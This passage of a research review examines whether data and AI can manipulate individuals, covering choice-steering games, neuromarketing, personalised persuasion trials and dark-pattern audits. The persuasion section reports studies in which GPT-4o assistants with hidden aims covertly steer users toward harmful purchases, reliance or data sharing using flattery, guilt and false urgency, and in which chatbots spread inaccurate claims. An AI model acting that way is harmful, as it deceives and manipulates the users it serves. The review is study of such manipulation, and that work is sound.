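In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face when they won a cent. A program tried to steer them toward one of the squares. It had to assign exactly 25 wins to each square, so neither was better overall, but it could decide when those wins became available. It learned to place the other square's wins mostly when the player was unlikely to choose that square. The 157 players picked the program's preferred square 70% of the time, compared with the 50% one might expect from equal numbers of wins.

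The program's success depended on which model it was trained against. In simulations, it steered a model of human players to the target square 76.4% of the time. A program trained against a standard learning algorithm steered the same human model there only 58.1% of the time.

Another game asked people to press a key when they saw a common shape and hold back when they saw a rare one. The program could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how each player was doing. The 139 people who played against the program made an average of 11.7 errors in 350 rounds, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. That is about one extra error every 160 rounds.

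The last game comes closest to ordinary manipulation. In each of ten rounds, a player received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the program. The experimenters tripled the investment, and the program chose how much to return. One version of the program was designed to earn as much as possible. It made generous repayments early, which encouraged people to invest, then cut them sharply and returned nothing in the final round. It earned significantly more than a program that made random repayments. Another version was designed to equalize earnings, and it produced a smaller gap in earnings than random repayments did. The same method can therefore be used for a fair aim, although the program still steers people without explaining how.

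The predictive model in all three games was built from other people's play. In the squares game and the investment game, the program also adjusted to each player's moves. The researchers didn't compare this with a fixed schedule for everybody, so the 70% figure doesn't measure how much adjusting to the individual contributed.

*From choice architecture to choice engineering* (Dan and Loewenstein, 2019) invited teams to compete at steering people's choices, using either mathematical models or psychological rules of thumb. The model-based designs were the most effective, according to a conference summary from the Italian research institute SISSA (2025). This is evidence that modelling people helps to steer their choices, but it doesn't show that modelling each person separately helps.

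Some players may be easier to steer than others. In *Attractor Inversion*, George, Iyer and colleagues studied the two-square game and the key-press game, and report that people's behaviour beforehand predicted their susceptibility, with a correlation of −0.60. They classed 36% of people as resistant. If susceptibility here means how far someone moved from their starting point, part of the correlation may arise because people who start further from where the program pushes them have more room to move. A company would want to know whether the prediction holds for a new game on another day.

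### From squares and digits to decisions that matter

These experiments mostly removed the usual reasons to prefer one option. Neither square was better overall, the digits had no correct reading, and most tasks forced people to answer even if they had no opinion. A strong preference should make someone harder to influence, as with the snacks. People choosing a doctor usually have a strong preference, and they can also ask others for advice.

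Altered images would also be a poor tool for the coffee shop. To make Ana read £25 as £23, it would have to print a 5 that could pass for a 3, but customers expect prices in clear type. She could look again, and she would see the real price on her bank statement a month later. It would be simpler for the shop to hide the price where she rarely looks.

The games are a better guide to what an online business could do, because they need only a record of someone's choices and some control over the rewards, and a shop has both. It could learn to offer Ana a discount just when she seems likely to cancel, and to stop being generous once she has settled into paying. Each discount would give her a real reason to stay, but the pattern would rely on her expecting the generosity to continue, as the investors did. Players in these games stood to win a few dollars at most, and people may be more careful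 with £25 a month. On the other hand, Dezfouli and colleagues made their program assign equal wins to both squares, a restriction that a shop would not face.

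## Neuromarketing studies and models of brain responses

Neuromarketing uses brain recordings and other bodily measurements to study how people respond to products and advertising. Brain scans of a few dozen people can modestly improve forecasts of what a whole market will choose. They are much less useful for predicting what one of those people will choose, and asking that person works better. AI models can now estimate the average person's brain response to a video without a scanner, which could make neuromarketing much cheaper. But Sahu and Pandey (2026) found in *A global predicted-fMRI drive signal from TRIBE does not predict YouTube replay* that one such estimate did not predict which moments of a video people replay.

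### What the instruments measure

fMRI tracks the oxygen in the blood that supplies active parts of the brain. The signal peaks about five seconds after whatever caused it, so fMRI is slow, but it can reach regions deep in the brain. EEG picks up electrical activity within milliseconds, mostly from near the brain's surface. Neuromarketers also use eye trackers, and electrodes on the skin that detect slight sweating. Sweating suggests that someone is aroused, but not whether they are pleased or annoyed.

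Many successful forecasts from brain activity have relied on the nucleus accumbens, a small region deep in the brain that becomes more active when people expect a reward. This gives fMRI an advantage, because it can measure activity that deep. Duke Fuqua's *Brain Scans Help Predict Ad Success* reports on a study that compared several measures of people's responses to advertisements and found that fMRI in particular helped explain which advertisements succeeded. Bollinger, one of the researchers, called the evidence preliminary and said the study might have had too little data to show how useful the other measures are.

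Activity in a brain region doesn't reveal what someone is thinking. *Data Triangulation in Consumer Neuroscience* describes a hypothetical researcher who finds that packages showing attractive models activate a region associated with reward. The same activity could come from personal memories, or from thinking about what other people have in mind. A company that says its advertisement "triggers desire" because a certain region became active may be drawing an unsupported conclusion. Forecasting partly avoids this problem because a signal can help predict sales even if nobody knows what it means.

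*A neural predictor of cultural popularity* (Berns and Moore, 2011) sets three conditions for testing whether brain scans can predict the success of a brand campaign. The people scanned should resemble the target customers, the scans should come before the campaign, and there should be sales figures or a similar measure to compare them with. A company deciding whether to pay for scans would also want them to improve on what the same people say when asked, and would want the forecast to work for products that the researchers did not use to fit their model.

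### Forecasting a market from a few brains

Knutson and Genevsky (2018), in *Neuroforecasting Aggregate Choice*, define neuroforecasting as using one group's brain activity to forecast the behaviour of a separate group. Berns and Moore did this with pop music. In 2006 they downloaded 120 songs by little-known musicians from MySpace, then scanned adolescents listening to 15-second clips and analysed data from 27 of them. In 2010 they looked up how well the songs had sold and found figures for 87. They had chosen the nucleus accumbens because its activity tracked how much the participants liked the songs, so its fit with the sales figures could not have influenced the choice.

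In *When Brain Beats Behavior*, Genevsky, Yoon and Knutson (2017) scanned the brains of 30 people as they decided whether to give money to 36 documentary film projects on the crowdfunding website Kickstarter. One decision, picked at random, was carried out. The projects were still raising money, and 18 later reached their targets. The researchers repeated the experiment with 32 new people and 36 projects.

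In *Neuroforecasting reveals generalizable components of choice* (2025), Genevsky, Tong and Knutson reused brain scans from two earlier experiments, one on crowdfunding and one on online videos, with 40 or fewer people in each. They used the scans to forecast the choices of new groups of internet users, 2,956 for the crowdfunding projects and 992 for the videos.

The table compares forecasts based on what participants said or chose with forecasts based on their brain activity. For results given as a percentage correct, the researchers treated 50% as chance.

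| What the researchers tried to predict | From what participants said or chose | From their brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Song sales | Correlation of 0.11 | Correlation of 0.32 |
| Whether a film project reached its target | 52.9% correct | 59.1% correct |
| The same, in the repeat experiment | 55.8% correct | 61.1% correct |
| Internet users' funding of projects | Explained 10% of the variation | Explained 25% |
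| Internet users' choices of videos | Explained less than 1% | Explained 22% |
| Whether a participant would personally fund a project | 86.4% correct | 57.8% correct |

Brain activity forecast the market better than participants' words and choices in every case, but most of the forecasts were weak. A correlation of 0.32 accounts for about 10% of the variation in song sales, measured on a logarithmic scale to reduce the influence of a few big hits. When Berns and Moore counted any song that sold 15,000 copies as a hit, their model identified 30% of the hits but wrongly flagged 20% of the other songs.

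For the film projects, 59.1% would mean about 21 correct forecasts out of 36, compared with 18 from guessing. The type of picture on each project's page would have been a better guide. Ten of the 12 projects with a picture of a face reached their targets, compared with six of the 12 with mainly text and two of the 12 with a place. Someone who predicted success for every face, failure for every place and the same result for all the text would have been right 26 times out of 36, or 72%. The comparison gives this rule an unfair advantage because the rule was drawn from the same 36 results, and brain activity still helped to forecast funding after the researchers allowed for the type of picture. But the result suggests that a company should try inexpensive clues, such as the type of picture, before it pays for a scanner.

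The repeat experiment is less convincing than it looks because 22 of its 36 projects missed their targets, so always predicting failure would also have been right 61.1% of the time. Comparing the result with 50% is fair only if the researchers first balanced the numbers of successes and failures, as they did when predicting individual choices.

The 2025 figures are larger and involve new people, but they measure how well a statistical model fits the projects and videos that the researchers used to build it. The model would probably do worse on a product that isn't in the data yet, which is what a company wants to know about.

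Other groups have found similar links. For *The prediction of market-level food choices by the neural valuation signal*, Kislov, Shestakova and colleagues (2023) scanned 22 people looking at 78 dishes from a restaurant chain's new menu. Activity in the ventral striatum, the area that contains the nucleus accumbens, correlated at 0.28 with the dishes' sales over a year. The researchers defined the region to measure in three ways, and this result came from the one based on their own participants' tastes. Sahu and Pandey cite a 2017 study by Scholz and colleagues in which activity in the ventral striatum and the medial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead, predicted which New York Times articles people shared widely. *Health news sharing is reflected in distributed reward-related brain activity* (Doré, Scholz and colleagues, 2020) linked a reward-related pattern across the whole brain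 to the sharing of health articles. The pattern added information beyond what participants reported.

### Why scans do better for crowds than for individuals

The last row of the table reverses the pattern. Participants' ratings of a film predicted whether they would fund it far better than their brain scans did (86.4% accuracy versus 57.8%, which is not much better than guessing). Combining the two gave 85.7%, so the scans added nothing. The 86.4% is probably too high, because participants rated the projects after making their choices and some may have adjusted their ratings to match.

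Genevsky and colleagues explain the difference by dividing the value that someone places on an option into two parts. For Ana and a bag of coffee, it would be

value to Ana = value shared with other people + value particular to Ana

Both the shared part and the personal part influence what Ana buys. If researchers average over 30 people, the shared part remains and the personal parts mostly cancel out. The nucleus accumbens seems to reflect more of the shared part, since participants' responses there were fairly similar (a correlation of about 0.4 between people in both experiments). Responses in the medial prefrontal cortex were less similar, and they helped predict what each participant chose but did not help forecast the market.

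This also fits the results when the researchers divided the internet users by how closely they resembled the people in the scanner. For crowdfunding, the scanned participants' choices explained 19% of the variation in choices among the most similar quarter of internet users, but only 8% among the least similar quarter. Their brain activity explained 21% and 23%, respectively.

Neuroforecasting works by discarding the differences between people, which a model of an individual has to capture. A company could use it to choose the most appealing of five advertisements to show to everybody, but would learn very little about how to influence a particular customer. It could learn more about that from the customer's past orders.

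### Stocking and selling groceries

A study reported in November 2026 tested brain scans as a way to predict how many store managers would stock a product and how well it would sell in the stores that stocked it. A German retail chain with nearly 7,000 stores gave the researchers sales data for 56 food and drink products. The researchers also surveyed 1,451 customers and scanned the brains of 44 people, who saw each product with its price and could buy it with real money.

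Dolan (2026), in *Can brain scans help retailers predict grocery sales?*, reports that surveys predicted the managers' decisions best, reducing errors by 11.3% compared with using only market data, such as prices and promotions. The most useful survey question asked people whether they thought others would buy the product. fMRI predicted sales to customers best, improving forecasts by 18%. This figure is also relative to market data alone, so the gain over a survey must be smaller unless the survey didn't help at all.

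In INSEAD Knowledge's *When Brain Scans Beat Surveys (and When They Don’t)*, the researchers report that fMRI's advantage was largest, and statistically significant, for products that customers considered innovative. People may find it hard to say whether they would buy something unlike anything they know. The survey worked equally well whether the answers came from the 1,451 customers or from the 44 people in the scanner, even though the larger group was demographically much more like the chain's shoppers.

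The researchers estimate that fMRI for 50 products costs about €30,000, twice as much as a survey, and could save the chain about €56,000 a year by helping it order the right amount of stock. Better forecasts of what people already want can save a shop money without changing anyone's mind.

### Small samples and private methods

Scanning more people makes the average brain response more reliable, and Genevsky and colleagues suggest that 20 to 25 people may be enough. The number of songs, films or dishes being forecast is easy to overlook, but it also limits what a study can show. With 87 songs, a correlation of 0.32 is compatible with a true value from about 0.1 to 0.5.

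Small sets of items also make published correlations more likely to be too high. With 36 items, a correlation has to reach about 0.33 to be statistically significant. If the true correlation were 0.2, every such study with a significant positive result would overstate it by more than 60%. Studies that find nothing may never be published. Researchers can also choose between several brain regions, region boundaries and time windows, which gives them more chances to find a correlation by luck.

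*Brain activity explains message effectiveness* (2025) pooled 16 neuroimaging studies. According to Dolan (2026), in *Neuroimaging data reveals a “common currency” for effective communication*, the data came from more than 500 people, and activity in regions associated with reward and with thinking about other people was a consistent sign that a message would be effective. A result that holds across many contexts is unlikely to be a fluke of one small sample, but pooling can't correct for studies that researchers never made available.

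Companies that sell neuromarketing are harder to assess. In *Brain imaging triggers marketing breakthroughs*, Plassmann warns that some are less rigorous than others and advises clients to check whether a firm employs scientists who know fMRI well. Gottwald, writing for the British Psychological Society's Research Digest, noted that even a published study that used fMRI to forecast chocolate sales left out some information for no clear reason. Gottwald also pointed out that universities have strict rules for fMRI research, while industry has no equivalent. If a firm does not publish its methods, outsiders can't tell whether it made its forecast before the sales came in, or how many other forecasts failed.

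### Predicting a brain response without a scanner

An encoding model could remove the need to scan anybody for each new advertisement. The best-known example is TRIBE v2, which Meta released in March 2026. d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2026), in *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience*, describe how it turns a video into a predicted fMRI scan:

1. Twice a second, three existing AI models convert the recent pictures, the sound and the spoken words into lists of numbers.
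2. A neural network combines these lists over a window of 100 seconds.
3. A final layer converts the result into predicted activity, second by second, at 20,484 points on the cortex, the brain's outer layer. The researchers also trained the model to predict activity at 8,802 points deeper in the brain, including the nucleus accumbens.

The final layer has separate settings for each person whose scans the model was trained on. In a tenth of the training examples, the researchers replaced these with a shared setting for an "unseen subject", so that the model could also make predictions for people it had no scans of. DeepGaze3.5-VL's "unknown" label serves the same purpose for gaze predictions.

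Meta's *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026) advertises data from more than 700 volunteers, but the researchers trained the model on only 25 of them, using 451.6 hours of brain scans recorded while they watched films and television or listened to stories. They used data from the other 695 to test it.

TRIBE v2's predictions for these new people were closer to the group's average response than most individual members' own scans were. In the best dataset, which covered 176 people, the predictions' correlation with the average was nearly 0.4, about twice that of a typical participant's scan. Running TRIBE v2 may therefore be a better way to find out how an average viewer's brain responds to a film than scanning one volunteer. One person's scan contains a lot of noise and reflects individual differences, and the model's prediction for an average viewer avoids both. Accuracy improved as the researchers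 added training data, with no sign of levelling off.

d'Ascoli and colleagues also adapted the model to individuals. They took half of each new person's scans, at most an hour, and trained the model on them once. This made predictions for that person significantly better in every dataset. The paper also reports a two- to four-fold improvement, but that is over a simple linear model trained from scratch on the same person. It isn't the individual gain, which would compare the adapted TRIBE v2 with the unadapted one. In any case, a company couldn't adapt the model in this way without the customer noticing, because it needs the customer to lie in a scanner.

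The model has other limitations that matter for manipulation. It treats the brain as a passive observer and does not predict what anyone will do. Its predictions for deep regions were two to three times less accurate than for the cortex, even for people whose data it was trained on. To save memory, it averages video information over the whole picture, which discards most of the information about where things are. The researchers expected this to hurt predictions in the parts of the brain that map the visual field, but *An In-Silico Audit of Topographic Organization in a Multimodal Brain-Response Model* (2026) points out that they did not test this. The model would be a poor tool for the coffee shop because it keeps little information about whether a price is at the lower left or the upper right.

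The public version of Meta's *TRIBE v2* is more limited still. According to its documentation, it predicts the response of an "average" person and covers only the cortex. Its licence forbids commercial use. Independent developers have begun to address these limits. Fernandez's *TRIBE v2 Subcortical Head (Lahner)* is an add-on that predicts activity in deep brain regions and is tuned to short videos. Concept2Brain (2026), a related model, generates artificial EEG responses to pictures or text.

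### A test on YouTube videos

If measured brain activity can help to forecast what a market will choose, predicted brain activity might too. In July 2026 Sahu and Pandey, who work at two AI companies, tested this on 48 YouTube videos, including music, comedy, talks and science. YouTube shows which parts of a popular video viewers replay most. The researchers ran the first minute of each video through TRIBE and reduced its predictions to one number per second:

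strength of response = √(average of the squared predicted activity at all 20,484 points)

The researchers then checked whether the predicted response was stronger at the moments people replayed. Viewers often replay openings, and the predicted response often fades during a clip, so the two could rise and fall together whatever the video contained. To prevent this, the researchers removed a smooth trend over time from both before comparing them.

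The paper almost certainly tested TRIBE v2, though its description of the model is inconsistent. The file it names is the one that Meta released as TRIBE v2, and it mentions data from more than 700 people. But it also refers to the winner of a 2025 competition and cites *TRIBE* (2025), the paper on the first version, which was trained on data from only four people.

The average correlation was 0.058, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.15, so the true correlation could easily be zero. The soundtrack's loudness had a similar correlation of 0.040, and the amount of movement in the picture had one of −0.061. Looking only at particular parts of the cortex didn't help, as the highest correlation for any of them was 0.088. Videos with stronger predicted responses didn't have more views or likes either.

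In one analysis, the researchers trained a second model to predict replays from the full pattern of predicted brain activity, but it did no better than a baseline that used no brain data. The baseline predicted the average replay curve of the other videos, and both methods reached a correlation of 0.47 on videos the model had not seen. When the researchers removed the trend over time more thoroughly, the model's correlation fell to 0.14, and its predictions matched unrelated videos just as well (0.15). A company that skipped these checks could advertise that its brain-based model predicts engagement and believe the claim.

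Sahu and Pandey give two main explanations for the failure. One is that a model trained to predict the typical response averages away the variation between people and between moments that a forecast of behaviour would need. Losing the differences between people is not a convincing explanation, because YouTube's replay data is itself an average over viewers, and neuroforecasting succeeds by using the responses people share. The researchers also built separate models for four people, and viewers did not tend to replay the moments when the four predicted responses were most alike (the correlation was −0.04). The evidence that the model loses differences between moments is slightly better. The video information that goes into TRIBE v2 was faintly linked with replays, while its brain predictions were not, but the link was statistically significant in only one of two versions of the analysis.

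The other explanation is that the downloadable model leaves out the nucleus accumbens, the region whose activity was used in most of the successful forecasts. This seems more plausible, and an encoding model that covers deep brain regions could test it. The tasks would still differ, because the earlier studies forecast which song or project would succeed, not which moment in a video people would replay.

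The test rules out correlations above about 0.14 for these videos, but not weaker ones. It covered only the first minute of each video, and all the videos were already popular, with at least 80,000 views, which makes it harder to see what separates successes from failures. People also replay moments for reasons that have little to do with enjoyment, such as missing a word or following a chapter marker. The replay data was fairly consistent, so random noise in it doesn't explain the result.

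Even a positive result would have been about viewers as a group. To test whether TRIBE v2 can predict what Tom replays, researchers would need his viewing history and some of his brain scans, and would have to compare a version of the model adapted to him with the ordinary one. A video platform already has his viewing history and could use it to predict what he will replay without modelling his brain.

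## Trials of persuasion tailored to one person

A video platform that could predict what a viewer will replay would still have to turn that prediction into influence. Persuasion trials are the closest test of whether knowing about a person makes them easier to influence, because some compare messages written for one kind of person with messages written for anybody. In the largest trial, using personal data changed opinions by less than half a point on a 100-point scale, while the conversation as a whole changed them by about eight points. Chatbots with a hidden aim have had large effects, but those trials don't show how much personal data contributed.

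### Three messages to compare

Suppose the coffee shop has two adverts, one showing a crowded party and the other showing someone reading alone. Half of its customers are outgoing and half are reserved. These invented figures give the percentage who buy after seeing each advert:

| Advert | Outgoing customers | Reserved customers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Party | 12% | 6% | 9% |
| Reading alone | 7% | 9% | 8% |
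| Whichever suits the customer | 12% | 9% | 10.5% |
| Whichever suits the other group | 7% | 6% | 6.5% |

Matching adverts to customers sells 4 percentage points more than mismatching them. Better writing can't explain this difference, because the mismatched condition uses the same two adverts with the audiences swapped. But matching sells only 1.5 points more than showing everyone the party advert, the better of the two. That smaller figure is the gain from tailoring, because a shop needs no personal data to show everyone its best advert.

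The shop also has to work out who is outgoing. If it guesses correctly 70% of the time, it sells to 0.7 × 10.5 + 0.3 × 6.5 = 9.3% of customers, which is hardly better than the 9% it would sell to if it ignored personality. Below 62.5% accuracy, it would do better to ignore personality.

### Adverts and donation appeals

In 2017 Sandra Matz and colleagues reported experiments on Facebook in which people clicked and bought more when an advert matched their personality. Dean Eckles, Brett Gordon and Garrett Johnson objected in 2018 that Facebook had not assigned viewers to the adverts at random. An advertiser picks an audience, but the platform's software decides who in that audience sees the advert, favouring people it predicts will respond. For example, if the software showed the matched version of a coffee advert to keener coffee drinkers, that version would sell more even if personality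 made no difference. Adding more viewers wouldn't remove this bias. Matching may still work, but the objection makes the reported size of the effect hard to trust.

Language models have since made it easy to write a different message for every type of person. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes a 2024 study in which Matz and colleagues used ChatGPT to fit adverts, political appeals and health messages to people's psychological profiles. Participants found the fitted messages more persuasive than general ones, and the fitted messages made them more willing to pay or donate.

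Caffier, Stavrova and Kleinberg (2026), in *Prosocial Persuasion at Scale?*, used all three kinds of message and real donations. Each participant read six short posts seeking donations to six cancer charities, then divided a 10-cent bonus between the charities and themselves. Some posts were tailored to the participant's age, sex, politics and religiosity, some to a person with different traits, and some to no one in particular. For example, an older, religious, right-leaning man would see posts for people like him, but also posts for young, left-leaning women who weren't religious. GPT-4.5 wrote half of the posts each participant saw, and people wrote the rest.

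In the first experiment, with 658 people, the personalised posts did not raise significantly more than the general ones. In the second, with 642 people and new human writers, personalised posts received 13.7% of the bonus on average, compared with 11.1% for general posts and 11.0% for mismatched ones. The gain over a general post was about a quarter of a cent. The difference between posts written by GPT-4.5 (13.3%) and posts written by people (10.5%) was about as large.

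In the second experiment, participants rated GPT-4.5's personalised posts 4.93 out of 7 for persuasiveness, its general posts 4.94, and its mismatched posts, which addressed people as somebody they were not, 4.55. Without the general posts for comparison, the 0.38-point gap between personalised and mismatched posts would have looked like a gain from personalisation, when it came from the mismatched posts being less persuasive. Similarly, adapting EyeFormer to the wrong viewer made its predictions worse than those of the population version.

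Even these general posts were not the best single message for everyone, because the researchers did not test many posts and keep the most persuasive one. A company would do that, which would probably shrink the gain from tailoring further. But Caffier and colleagues sorted people into only 24 groups, so a message written for one individual might be more persuasive than one written for a group.

### Political conversations

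Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) studied debates in which GPT-4 or a human argued with or without personal data about their opponent. According to *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), GPT-4 with personal data was more persuasive than human opponents. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the data, because GPT-4 may argue better than most people even without it.

*Personalized to Persuade* also describes political experiments by Lin and colleagues. In the first three, everyone received chatbot answers adapted to their stated political preferences, and a later analysis identified personalisation as the most effective strategy. A fourth experiment added a control group that received answers without personalisation, and personalisation no longer showed an advantage.

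*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. In three experiments, 76,977 adults in the UK rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100, talked with one of 19 language models that tried to change their minds, and rated the statements again. The conversations averaged nine minutes. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

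The researchers personalised some of the conversations in one of three ways:

- They gave the model the participant's initial rating and the reasons the participant had written for it.
- They trained the model on earlier conversations, along with the opinions, age, party and other details of the people in them.
- They used a second model, which had the same kinds of details about the participant, to pick the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies.

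The third method closely resembles the one described in the argument for concern, except that it uses sentences instead of displays. Yet none of the methods added more than one point. The table compares their average effect with the effects of other changes the researchers tested.

| Change | Extra movement in opinion, in points out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Using personal data | 0.43 (95% confidence interval 0.22 to 0.64) |
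| Training a model with ten times as much computing power | 1.59 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, instead of just to be persuasive | 2.29 |
| Picking replies with a model that predicts persuasion (two open models) | 2.32 |
| Talking with GPT-4o instead of reading a 200-word message by it | 2.94 |
| Using the March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 one | 3.50 |

A model told only to be as persuasive as possible moved opinions by 8.34 points, and personal data increased that effect by roughly a twentieth. The confidence interval for the increase excludes zero, but a campaign would gain about five times as much by adding one line to the prompt asking for facts.

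The 0.43 points measure the value of knowing about someone before the conversation starts. A chatbot without a profile can still tailor its argument by answering each objection. This may explain some of the 2.94-point advantage of conversation over a written message, although a conversation also takes longer and leaves room for more facts. Similarly, in the gaze models, a viewer's last few fixations improved prediction more than a profile of their habits did.

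Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people mainly by giving them information. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.30 points more opinion change. Many of the claims were wrong, so the persuasion was less rational than it looks. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on facts, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The falsehoods may not have caused the persuasion, because telling one model to invent evidence did not make it significantly more persuasive. But people still came away with false beliefs. A month after talking with GPT-4o, participants retained 36% to 42% of the original change in opinion.

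*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) describes the findings on personalisation as still conflicting, and notes that most research on AI persuasion concerns public policy in Britain and the United States. *Personalized to Persuade* reports a suggestion that demographic data is too crude, and that personalisation needs personality traits or moral values to work. Matz's results fit this suggestion, and the trials by Hackenburg and colleagues can't rule it out, because they used data on opinions and demographics but not personality.

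### Assistants with a hidden aim

The political chatbots argued openly for a position, but the assistant in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pretended to help. The 233 participants considered three imaginary decisions, either about purchases or about emotional problems such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. In the purchases, one harmful option, much like Ana's coffee, had a low initial price but recurring fees that eventually exceeded the buyer's budget.

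Participants rated the options, discussed them with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated them again. A neutral version of the assistant tried to serve the user. A manipulative version secretly tried to steer the user toward one of the harmful options. Under its instructions, it would earn 100 points if the user came to prefer that option and none if the user chose the good one. A third version had the same aim and a list of tactics, including flattery, guilt and false urgency.

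| | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful option, purchases | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful option, emotional problems | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Switched towards the good option, purchases | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |

These effects are far larger than the effects of personalisation in the political trials. The list of tactics made no difference to how often people switched, so a company wouldn't need a psychologist to write the instructions. Few people seemed to notice the manipulation. In the purchase decisions, 86.8% of those who talked with the manipulative assistant called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. The experimenters didn't ask about motives directly, so more people may have been suspicious.

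Real purchases would probably show a smaller effect. The products had no brands, nobody spent any money, and participants couldn't look up reviews elsewhere. Even the neutral assistant saw more than a quarter of purchase decisions move to a harmful option, which suggests that many people had only weak preferences. (The count includes switches from one harmful option to another.)

All three assistants, including the neutral one, had the participant's personality scores, so the 33-point difference in purchases measures the effect of the hidden aim and doesn't show whether tailoring had any effect.

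Shen, Luvsanchultem and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Puppet Master*, separately varied the model's aim and whether it tailored its replies to the user. They asked 1,035 people in Britain and the United States to seek everyday advice from GPT-4o on subjects such as investing or loneliness. In some conversations the model's hidden aim was to make the user rely on AI, spend more or share more data. In others its hidden aim was benign, or it had none. For example, a user who felt lonely would rate the statement "AI can provide emotional or mental health support" before and after talking with a model whose hidden aim was to increase their dependence on it.

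Across all the conversations, people's beliefs moved by an average of 15.7 points out of 100, in either direction. A harmful hidden aim roughly doubled the odds that a belief would move in the harmful direction. That result combines conversations with and without a profile of the user, so it doesn't show what the profile added. The profiles covered personality, moral values, life goals and demographics. Human raters judged a small sample of conversations and found the personalised ones more personal, at 3.83 out of 5 against 2.00 for the others. The model had evidently used the profiles, but these ratings don't show whether that made it more persuasive.

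Shen and colleagues also tested whether language models could predict how far each person's belief would move. GPT-4o's predictions from the conversation and initial rating correlated with the real changes at 0.460. Adding the person's demographics, personality, values and goals changed the correlation to 0.453. Only one of the four models tested became noticeably better with this profile (0.384 to 0.424). For these models, the conversation seemed to be more useful than the profile for predicting a person's susceptibility.

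### Reading the body during a conversation

In *Sensed but Not Told*, Wei, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave a chatbot access to people's heart rate and pupil size. Unlike a fixed profile, these measurements can show a person's reactions as they talk, so this trial comes closest to using attention data. Twenty-four people wore a virtual reality headset and had four spoken conversations with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against opinions they held. In two of the conversations, the model received the measurements and instructions to infer the person's state and adapt its tone without mentioning the signals. Participants learned about this only halfway through.

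Before participants knew whether the chatbot had their signals, they rated it 3.75 out of 7 for persuasiveness when it did and 2.33 when it didn't. Across all four conversations, they moved 0.57 points further towards the chatbot's view on a seven-point scale when it had the signals (95% confidence interval 0.06 to 1.07). They moved at least one point towards its view in 53% of conversations with the signals and 26% of those without.

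These are large effects, but the signals may not have caused them. Whenever the model received the signals, it also received extra instructions, which led it to ask a question in 68% of its replies, compared with 92% without sensing. If people find a chatbot more convincing when it makes statements, a company could get the same benefit by telling its chatbot to ask everybody fewer questions. A control in which the model received the same instructions but another participant's heart rate and pupil size would have tested this, but Wei, Qu and colleagues did not include one. With 24 participants, the true effect could also be much smaller than the estimate.

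After participants learned about the sensing, the difference in ratings fell from 1.42 points to 0.33, but there was no clear evidence of a change in how far the sensing moved their opinions. Because the conversations in which they knew about it always came last, tiredness or familiarity might explain the smaller difference in ratings. Knowing about the sensing also didn't help people spot its effects. One participant said of the chatbot, "I couldn't really tell what it was doing with it."

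### From arguments to displays

Most of these trials tailored arguments and tone to a person's demographics, personality or stated opinions. None chose what to display by measuring where a person looks. Pupil size can change with arousal, effort or the brightness of a scene, but it doesn't reveal whether someone has read a particular part of a page.

The small gains from tailoring arguments may partly reflect how much people have in common. A fact that gives one person a good reason to support a policy usually gives others one too, so the best general argument is hard to improve on. The gaze benchmarks suggest that lapses of attention mostly don't differ more between people than reasons do, at least when people are looking at photographs.

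Arguments also work differently from hidden prices. The political chatbots persuaded people by adding information, which they could question during the conversation, but Ana can't object to a price she hasn't noticed. The assistant with the list of tactics came closer to hiding a price, since 23.1% of its replies in the purchase decisions tried to divert the user from an option's drawbacks, for example by suggesting that they look at the features before worrying about the price. It did this in words, though, and users already had descriptions of all four options in front of them.

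## Audits and experiments on dark patterns

The persuasion trials tailored words, whereas Ana's coffee shop relies on page layout. Hiding a price where customers won't see it is a dark pattern, like the airline's small print about skipping seat selection. Audits have found dark patterns on between a tenth and nearly all of the sites and apps examined, and in one experiment a mild version more than doubled the number of people who accepted an offer. Those designs were the same for everybody. The audits identified none adapted to one person, but their methods would probably have missed such a design.

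### Designs that depend on attention

Gray and colleagues group dark patterns into five strategies, which Chen, Shen and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Deception at Scale*. Interface interference uses the look of a page to push people towards a choice. Sneaking hides or delays important information. Social engineering exploits social pressure and common biases. Forced action makes people complete extra steps before they can use a feature, and obstruction makes a task harder than it needs to be.

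The table lists designs that work at least partly through attention or perception. Its examples come from real shops in *Dark Patterns at Scale* (Mathur, Acar and colleagues, 2019) and from test pages in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), a study of AI agents that operate websites.

| Design | Example | Role of attention or perception |
|---|---|---|
| Low-contrast opt-out | A shop greys out the option to refuse marketing, although it still works | People take a working option for a disabled one |
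| Visual prominence | A checkout page gives the basic plan less visual weight than the premium plan | The cheaper plan attracts less attention |
| Hidden cost | A florist adds a $2.99 handling charge at the last step | The charge is not on screen when people compare prices |
| Hidden subscription | A wine seller offers an $89 service and mentions the yearly renewal only behind a "Learn More" link | People have little reason to look behind the link |
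| Countdown timer | An offer "expires" in 60 minutes but remains available afterwards | The moving clock draws the eye and makes the deadline look real |
| Interruption | A pop-up repeatedly asks for the user's location | The pop-up pulls attention away from the task |

Other dark patterns work even on people who notice and understand them. One shop in the 2019 audit let customers join its discount club online but made them phone to cancel. A model of someone's gaze would add little to that design and would be most useful for designs that depend on people overlooking something.

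### How an audit works

Mathur and colleagues' audit of shopping websites had four stages:

1. Sampling. The researchers started with a list of 361,102 popular websites and used software to pick out the shops, then the shops in English, which left 19,455.
2. Crawling. A program imitated a shopper by opening product pages, adding items to the cart and going to the checkout, without paying. It collected 53,180 product pages from 11,286 shops.
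3. Grouping. The program cut the pages into about 13 million pieces of text. The researchers removed duplicates, and software sorted the rest into 10,277 groups of similar messages.
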